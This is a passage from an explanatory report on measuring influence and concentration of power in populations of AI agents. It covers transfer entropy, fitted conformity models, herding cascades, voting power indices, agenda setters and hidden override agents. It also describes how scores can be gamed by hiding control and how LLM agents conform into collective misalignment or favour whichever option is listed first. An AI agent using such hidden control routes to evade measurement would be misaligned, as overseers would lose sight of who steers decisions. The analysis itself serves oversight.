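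A common source can create transfer entropy between two agents when neither influences the other. Suppose a test passes or fails with equal probability every hour. Agent K reports the result after one minute and agent J after two, and neither reads the other's report. K's report predicts J's perfectly, so the transfer entropy from K to J is one bit. If the analyst has the test results, including them in the calculation reduces the transfer entropy to 0.

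Transfer entropy can miss influence when agents are redundant. If K and L always post identical messages and J follows them, an analyst who controls for either one will find no transfer entropy from the other to J. Overdetermination causes the same problem in experiments.

The method also needs a lot of data. If each agent has two possible actions and the analyst uses the last five actions of both agents, the pair has 1,024 possible joint histories. Even with no influence, 10,000 observations would give a transfer entropy of about 0.07 bits on average. Across many pairs, these false scores add up and make influence look more evenly spread than it is. Shuffling *k*'s actions in time and recalculating shows the score that chance alone would produce.

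### Fitted models of social pull

An analyst who makes more assumptions can fit a model of how agents respond to each other. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with records from about 10,000 simulated communities, most with 32 agents. The agents answered a yes–no question or chose between two answers to a maths problem, exchanged messages for eight rounds, and could change their answers after each round. Each agent had two inboxes, one for messages from "friendly" connections and one for messages from "unfriendly" ones.

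In the model, opinions are +1 or −1, and the probability that agent *i* next chooses +1 is

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʰ), where *h* = *f* × (sum of friendly neighbours' opinions) + *u* × (sum of unfriendly neighbours' opinions) + *g*ᵢ

The numbers *f* and *u* measure the pull of each kind of neighbour, and *g*ᵢ is the agent's own leaning. El and colleagues write the model with three coefficients for the two kinds of neighbour. The data can't determine all three separately, but they can determine *f* and *u*. The table gives the values for the maths problems. The last two columns come from a version that allows neighbours with the right answer to have a stronger pull.

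| Model | Friendly neighbour | Unfriendly neighbour | Friendly and right | Friendly and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.22 | 2.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.12 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 2.04 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 1.16 |

These effects are strong enough that, if everything else is balanced, changing one friendly neighbour's opinion moves a GPT-4o-mini agent's chance of choosing +1 between 5% and 95%. The model predicted agents' next opinions on new questions with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. A version without neighbours did little better than guessing for three of the four language models. The evidence that neighbours influence agents is also stronger than most logs provide, because the researchers fitted the model on randomly generated networks. In a group that forms naturally,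 neighbours may agree because they were already alike.

El and colleagues conclude that agents with the right answer have more influence, which would explain why the communities became more accurate. The records fit this explanation, but they also fit another. In the model, giving right neighbours extra influence is mathematically the same as giving all neighbours equal influence and adding a push towards the right answer that grows with the number of neighbours, whatever their answers. Such a push might come from agents working through the problem again each round. An experiment that changed only the neighbours' answers could separate the two explanations, but the paper leaves interventions to future work.

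The fitted numbers also describe kinds of neighbour rather than individual agents. To score one agent, an analyst could flip its opinion inside the fitted model and simulate the rest of the run. Because this changes the model and not the agents themselves, the result depends on how well the model fits. A single log also records only one way the run could have gone. When El and colleagues ran the same community four times with the same question and connections, the runs often ended differently.

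Some models are simpler still and assume that each agent responds only to the group's overall split. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits two numbers, a "majority force" and a bias towards one option. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size, while the bias tended to shrink. Giordano De Marzo, a social scientist who studies such groups, says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that all the AI models his team tested follow the same law "with only one number changing between them". Such a model assumes that every agent has equal influence, but it can still predict that the whole group will settle on one option.

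### Concentrated outcomes without an influential agent

A whole group of agents may end up doing the same thing without any one agent having started it. In the song experiments of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, the average Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares rose from 0.446 without influence to 0.706 when agents saw how many recommendations each song had, and to 0.794 when the list was also sorted by popularity. But each agent acted only once and could recommend at most four songs, so activity was spread almost evenly among the agents.

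The early agents mattered more than the late ones. In the eight models without extended reasoning, when lists were sorted, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents had an average correlation of 0.93 with their shares among all later agents. The final shares had a correlation of only 0.34 with the songs' popularity when agents chose alone. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, the two figures were 0.998 and 0.118. A preference for titles near the top of a list probably doesn't explain this, because most of the models showed little such preference when the order was random.

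The order in which agents act can greatly affect their influence. Suppose agents estimate a quantity one after another, and each takes a plain average of its own evidence and all earlier estimates. The second agent's estimate is half its own evidence and half the first agent's. The third agent averages its own evidence with two estimates that both contain the first agent's evidence, so the first agent's evidence again makes up half of the result. It also makes up half of every later estimate, even the thousandth. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that on most natural networks this asymmetry prevents a group from reliably learning the truth.

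As in debates, this influence comes from an agent's place in the order. Removing the first 30 agents before the next run would only put 30 others first. An analyst deciding which agents to watch should therefore check whether the same ones score highly across many runs with different orders.

In other groups, even going first doesn't affect the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated naming games in which random pairs of agents each chose one of two words and tried to match. All the agents in a population followed the same language model's response probabilities and remembered their last five encounters, so none had a special position or ability. Larger populations were more likely to settle on one particular word. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose that word.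 The threshold was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

In the preprint of the study (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", and the fraction of runs that ended with "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 across four increasing population sizes. At the largest size, every run ended with "African", and replacing one agent's first word would almost never change that. Yet a log of any single run would show one agent saying "African" first and thousands saying it afterwards, which could make the first agent look influential.

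The group's choice may also differ from what its members prefer individually. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". An analyst who saw this shift might well suspect a persuasive agent, although the game had none.

### Why similarity looks like influence

Agents may act alike because they have the same training. METR thought that two agents on the July message board had invented personal mailboxes independently, but a log shows only that one mailbox appeared five hours before the other. Shared instructions can also make agents act alike. If an operator updates the prompt of 1,000 agents, the first to act on the update will look like a leader. All the agents in Venkatesh and Cui's experiments had the same model, base prompt and tools, so similar claims don't show that one agent took an idea from another.

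Links between similar agents make this worse. *Networks* (2016) defines *homophily* as the tendency to associate with others who have similar characteristics. Suppose half the agents run on a model that adopts a new tool 80% of the time, and the other half on a model that adopts it 20% of the time, regardless of what other agents do. If agents follow only agents with the same model, an agent adopts the tool 68% of the time when its contact did, and 32% of the time when its contact did not. An analyst could mistake this gap for a large effect of one agent on another, but it disappears when comparing only agents that run on the same model.

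Real platforms probably have both homophily and social influence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites work by Hashemi and Macy that found both among about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a platform populated by AI agents. Comparing agents with the same model and prompt removes some of the homophily, but agents may also choose contacts for their similar tasks or histories, which the log may not record.

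Running the analysis backwards in time is a useful check. If an agent's messages seem to influence what others did before it posted them, the method is picking up similarity or a common cause. Arbitrary details can also be direct evidence of copying. An agent that uses another's random 20-character file name almost certainly got it from that agent or from someone who copied it. A meaningful name is much weaker evidence, since 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose "mvp-game-loop" on their own.

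The best evidence in a log comes from accidents that determine who sees a message. The mass resets of virtual machines in OpenAI's July test may be one example. If the resets affected agents regardless of what they were working on, an analyst could compare agents that missed an assignment because of a reset with agents that received it. A reset might also change what an agent did next, so the comparison should include resets that happened when nobody had posted anything important.

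## Testing the measures on populations with known structure

A low HHI may mean that influence is dispersed, or that the measure failed to detect a leader. Analysts usually can't tell which is true in a real group of agents, because nobody knows the group's true structure. They can, however, build small artificial populations with a known structure and check each measure against that structure.

The baseline population has nine agents with one vote each, deciding by simple majority. Each agent votes by tossing its own fair coin. Each agent is decisive in 27.3% of votes, the HHI is 0.111 and the effective number of agents is nine. Every sound measure should show equal influence here. Each of the other populations differs from the baseline in one way.

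### A leader with followers, and copies of one model

In the first population, four agents copy the vote of a leader, and the other four still toss coins. The voting rule has not changed, so the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices still assign each agent 1/9 of the power. Flipping votes and letting the other agents react gives different results.

- If the experimenter flips the leader's vote, the four followers switch too. Five votes are a majority, so the outcome always changes.
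- If the experimenter flips a follower's vote after it has copied the leader, the other four members of the bloc don't move. The outcome changes only when all four outsiders oppose them, which happens 1 time in 16.
- Flipping an outsider's vote never changes the outcome.

The scores add up to 1 + 4/16 = 1.25, so the leader's share is 0.8, each follower's is 0.05 and each outsider's is 0. The HHI is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65.

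The result depends on whether the experimenter intervenes before or after the copying. Van den Brink, Rusinowska and Steffen (2011), in *Measuring Power and Satisfaction in Societies with Opinion Leaders*, count how often the outcome changes when an agent's own inclination switches, rather than its vote. A follower scores 0 because it copies the leader whatever its own inclination. By this count, a leader whom at least half of the others follow is a dictator, so the HHI here is 1. The 0 is a follower's value to someone who can change only its inclination, and the 1/16 applies if they can change its vote directly.

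In one example, five agents vote by majority and each starts with a score of 0.375. When one agent starts copying another, the leader's score doubles to 0.75, the follower's falls to 0, and the other three agents' scores fall to 0.25. If the follower instead has three leaders and copies them only when they all agree, every agent's score stays at 0.375. Three leaders who agree are already a majority, so the copying never affects the result.

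That is correct for influence over the outcome, but it doesn't show that the follower often gives up its own view. Grabisch and Rusinowska, in *Influence Indices*, criticise the older Hoede–Bakker index because it too considers only the final decision and so conceals how the players influence each other. To find out who steers whom, an analyst also has to measure the effect on each agent's vote.

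We can also build the copying into the voting rule and calculate an ordinary Banzhaf index from the agents' inclinations. Molinero, Riquelme and Serna (2016), in *Measuring satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators*, show that this works for a broad class of leader–follower models. They also prove that the calculation is #P-hard in general, even with only leaders and followers and nobody in between, though it is fast for some strict hierarchies. That difficulty doesn't matter for a group as small as this one, and finding out who copies whom is harder in practice.

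The second population replaces the leader and followers with five copies of one model that always agree. Its voting record is identical to the first population's, so no calculation based only on the votes can distinguish the two. Timestamps may not help, since one copy might always answer first. Flipping one agent's vote distinguishes them, because the other four change their votes too if that agent is the leader, but not if it is a copy.

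But flipping the copies one at a time gives each a score of only 1/16, as calculated earlier. To find the real source of control, the experimenter has to change something all five copies share, such as the model or its instructions. All five votes then switch, and the shared model scores 1.

### An agent that sets the agenda

Voting indices take the proposal as given. In *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, Nurmi (2011) argues that they therefore miss the power of whoever sets the agenda, which can matter far more than a small change in someone's number of votes.

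Suppose the nine agents have to choose between plans A, B and C. Three agents rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Six agents then prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. One agent, the setter, chooses which two plans the group votes on first, and the winner then faces the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
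|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The plan that the setter holds back always wins, so the setter can get any result it wants. Every vote is 6–3, so no agent could change a result by switching its own vote. An experimenter who flips only votes therefore gets nine scores of zero, and the influence shares are undefined. Changing the order of the votes changes the result every time and gives the setter a score of 1. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) defines power as how sensitive the outcome is to an individual player, which covers both cases.

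The table assumes that agents vote for the plan they prefer in each vote. If B faces C first, agents that look ahead can see that B would then lose to A, while C would beat A. They therefore treat the first vote as a choice between A and C, and C wins. A setter that wants A can save B for the second vote instead. The first vote is then in effect a choice between A and B, and A wins. In this cycle, looking ahead changes which order the setter needs but doesn't reduce its power.

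The setter can even make a plan win when every agent prefers another plan. Suppose all nine agents rank a fourth plan, D, just below A. If the agents vote for what they prefer, C beats A, B beats C, and D beats B, so D wins although all nine prefer A. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that, under fairly weak assumptions about preferences, a setter can generally design an agenda that leads to almost any option.

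In practice setters have less control than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the setter must know everyone's preferences and voters must act on even tiny differences between options. They also show that reaching an extreme option can take an impractically long agenda if the voters come close to having a central option that nothing can beat. Parliaments also normally put the status quo in the last vote, so the final result must be the status quo or something that beats it. If A is the status quo in the example, the setter can get A or C but not B.

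A setter can also have power without a cycle. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) study a setter that wants the largest possible budget and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Suppose nine agents want 10, 20, 30, and so on up to 90 hours of computing time for a project. Each votes for whichever option is closer to its ideal and accepts the proposal if there is a tie. If rejection would leave the project with 40 hours, the setter can get 60. If rejection would leave it with nothing, the setter can get 100, which is more than any of the nine wants. The four agents that want more than 50 hours prefer 100 to none, and the agent that wants 50 is indifferent, so it accepts and completes the majority.

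The setter's power here depends on the fallback, which it may not control. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of Oregon, where the fallback for a school district's budget depended on what the district had spent in 1916. An intervention that used only one fallback could give a badly wrong estimate of the setter's influence under another.

The order of a list can give agenda power over AI agents to whoever sets it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent chose the first of two products in 56% of 14,976 trials. The effect was much larger in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where two small models chose between tools with identical descriptions. A tool's share of the choices was 72 percentage points higher when it came first. For one of the models, the effect disappeared when only one tool could do the job. Every model in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) strongly favoured the first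 offer it received, and two accepted it every time under some conditions. So an agent that sorts the options or decides whose offer arrives first may have a lot of influence over close decisions but little over clear ones.

### Rotating, standby and loud agents

In the rotating population, a different agent decides alone in each of nine rounds, so the HHI in each round is 1. Each agent's share averaged over all nine rounds is 1/9, which gives an HHI of 0.111, the same as in the baseline. Grouping the rounds into periods of three gives an HHI of 0.333 for each period. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers measure the decentralisation of blockchains, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) warn that results can depend heavily on the choice of time window.

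The raw scores distinguish the rotation from the baseline even when the shares don't. Each agent decides 11% of the rounds in the rotation and is decisive in 27% of votes in the baseline. The single-round figures also differ. When nine agents vote 5–4, all five on the winning side are decisive and the HHI is 0.2. With any larger margin, nobody is decisive. An ordinary majority vote therefore can't produce a single-round HHI of 1.

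The pooled figure is more useful for judging the effect of one agent failing permanently, since it reflects the group's loss of one decision in nine. The single-round figure is more relevant when a single bad decision could do irreversible damage, because an attacker then needs to control only one agent at the right time.

The standby controller is a tenth agent. It has no vote, but it can replace any result with one of its own, though it has never done so. It does not appear in the records. If an analyst adds it as an idle agent, the Gini coefficient of activity rises from 0 to 0.1. This rise is misleading because it comes from treating the most powerful agent as the least influential.

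Removing the controller changes nothing, but making it use its override can change every result. Van den Brink and colleagues cite Peter Morriss's definition of abilities as "things that we can do when we want", by which the controller has power whether or not it acts. But the HHI barely reflects this power. If the controller scores 1 and each of the nine voters scores 0.273, the controller's share is 0.29 and the HHI is only 0.14. The voters keep their scores because the controller stays idle while the experimenter tests them. The controller's raw score of 1 is more informative than any summary of the shares.

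A test set also needs a population that could cause a false alarm. Here, one agent sends half of all messages, the other eight split the rest equally, and no agent reads the messages. Activity has an HHI of 0.28 and a Gini coefficient of 0.39, although the votes are the same as in the baseline.

### What each measure finds

In the table below, "misses" means the measure gives the same result as for the baseline. "Misreads" means the result differs from the baseline but gives the wrong idea of who has influence. All voters are equally active except in the last population. The indices and minimal coalitions come from the formal rules, without information about who copies whom.

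| Population | HHI of activity | Gini of activity | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Minimal coalitions | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and four followers | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | detects |
| Five copies of one model | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | detects if it changes the model, otherwise misreads |
| Agenda setter | misses | misses | misses | misses | detects in part | detects if it changes the agenda |
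| Rotating leader | misses | misses | detects by round | detects by round | detects | detects by round |
| Standby controller | misses | misreads | misses | misses | detects | detects if it triggers the override |
| Loud agent | misreads | misreads | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Minimal coalitions reveal the standby controller because it forms a coalition by itself. They reveal only part of the agenda setter's power. No plan can pass unless the setter puts it to a vote, so the setter belongs to every minimal coalition. But each coalition also contains four other agents, which suggests that the setter has to win their support. In the cycle, however, the setter can get a majority for any plan just by choosing the order of votes.

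Intervention can detect all five structures, but only if the experimenter changes the right thing. Someone who doesn't know about an override won't test it. It therefore makes sense to list the minimal coalitions first, to identify which permissions to test, and then use interventions to find influence that the permissions don't show.

These populations follow simple rules, and real agents may not. A good second test is to build the same structures with language models, for example by instructing four agents to copy a fifth, and then check whether a measure calculated from the logs identifies the fifth. Minegishi and colleagues ran a similar test, a naming game with planted labels. They also ran populations of a single model with no starting labels, where the winning label varied by chance. In populations split equally between a larger and a smaller model, the larger model's label won 67%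 to 83% of the trials, depending on the model family. These trials are a weaker test of a measure than a planted leader would be, because the researchers knew only the labels in advance, not which model had more influence.

### How to get a low score without sharing influence

A designer whose work is judged by a concentration score has an incentive to lower the score in the easiest way available, and most of the easy ways do not change who has control.

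Splitting one agent into several identities always lowers an HHI that counts each identity separately. Some measures are designed to fall in this way. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, proposes the HHI of the Deegan–Packel index, which is based on minimal coalitions. This measure falls by half if every member of a group is replaced by two identical members who must both agree. That is reasonable if the new members are different people who share a position, but if they are copies of one model, influence in the group is no less concentrated than before.

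Adding idle agents doesn't lower the HHI and usually raises the Gini, so a designer judged by the Gini would leave inactive agents off the list. Ovezik and colleagues found that the choice of whom to count can reverse a trend. In their Bitcoin data, the Gini for the 1,000 richest holders and the Gini for all holders had a correlation of −0.93 over time, so one usually rose when the other fell.

Rubber-stamp agents distort the measures more than idle ones do. Suppose one agent writes software releases, and four reviewers have to approve each release but never refuse. The only minimal coalition contains all five agents, so the Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them 0.2, and the average number of participants needed rises from one to five. Replacing an approval with a refusal also makes each reviewer look influential, because any refusal would block the release. Asking each reviewer to respond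 again avoids this error, since a reviewer that always approves has an effect of 0. But a careful reviewer that has seen only good releases would also score 0, so the best test is to submit a bad release and see who stops it.

If the controlling agent has a backup that can do the same job, the outcome is overdetermined, so both agents score 0 in experiments that remove one agent at a time.

Rotating the title of leader among agents lowers any concentration score that pools several rounds. The highest single-round HHI would still show the concentration, unless the same agent secretly directs each new leader. In that case, the rotation changes only who leads under the formal rules, and an experimenter would have to intervene on the hidden agent to detect its influence.

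The easiest way to lower the voting indices is to move control outside the vote. A designer can give nine agents equal votes, which lowers the HHI of voting power to 0.111, while letting one agent choose the options or override the result. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of parties that could together take control of a blockchain. The coefficient measures concentration only within a given system architecture.

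Finally, a designer can choose the measure after seeing the results. Abe notes that a permanent member of the UN Security Council has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent member by the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times by the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times by the Deegan–Packel index. Critics of the Council therefore have a reason to cite the Shapley–Shubik index, and its supporters have a reason to cite the Deegan–Packel index. The choice of index also changes the HHI. If we treat abstentions as no votes, the effective number of members, out of 15, is about 5.2 by Shapley–Shubik, 7.0 by Banzhaf and 12.3 by Deegan–Packel.

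Enlarging the group can have a similar effect. In 2005 four countries proposed expanding the Council to 11 permanent and 14 non-permanent members. By Abe's measure, its concentration would have fallen from 0.081 to 0.077 even if all 11 permanent members had a veto and a resolution needed only one of the other 14 votes. It would have fallen because the Council had more permanent members, even though the non-permanent members would have had less influence than they do now.

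### Choosing and reporting a measure

The following procedure makes most of these problems visible to a reader.

1. **State the concern, the decisions and the period.** Someone worried that the group depends on one agent needs different scores from someone worried about an attacker. Fix these choices before calculating anything, along with the measure and the rule for including agents.

2. **Choose what counts as one agent, and report at least one alternative.** Lei and Lei did this for their activity score, whose Gini rose from 0.582 to 0.625 under an alternative assumption that merged seats.

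3. **Choose a score that fits the concern.** Use the absolute Banzhaf index for power under a voting rule, minimal coalitions for what agents have permission to do, and interventions for their actual effects. Use activity only when nothing better is available, and call it activity rather than influence.

4. **Test the score on planted structures.** Include a population with no leader and one with a loud but powerless agent, and use as many agents and decisions as the real data contain. If the score can't detect a planted leader, it can't show that a real group has none.

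5. **Check whether the differences could be chance.** *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in influence comes from lasting differences between agents, rather than from the network or the statement they are discussing. It then tests whether the agents' part differs from zero. In small samples, comparing the HHI with its value for equally influential agents is a simpler check.

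6. **Report more than one number.** Give the raw scores, the largest share, the HHI with its effective number, and a confidence interval. Add the Gini if membership is fixed and participation matters. For decisions made in rounds, give the highest single-round HHI as well as the pooled one.

7. **List the routes to control that nobody tested.** These may include the agenda, overrides, shared models and shared instructions.

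For the population with a leader, a report might state that nine agents decided by majority, and that the experimenter flipped each agent's vote and let the others react. The leader's raw score was 1, its share was 0.8 and the HHI was 0.65, equivalent to about 1.5 equally influential agents. The voting indices alone gave an HHI of 0.111. The report should add that the experimenter did not change the agenda or the models, so the test can't rule out a more powerful agent behind the leader.
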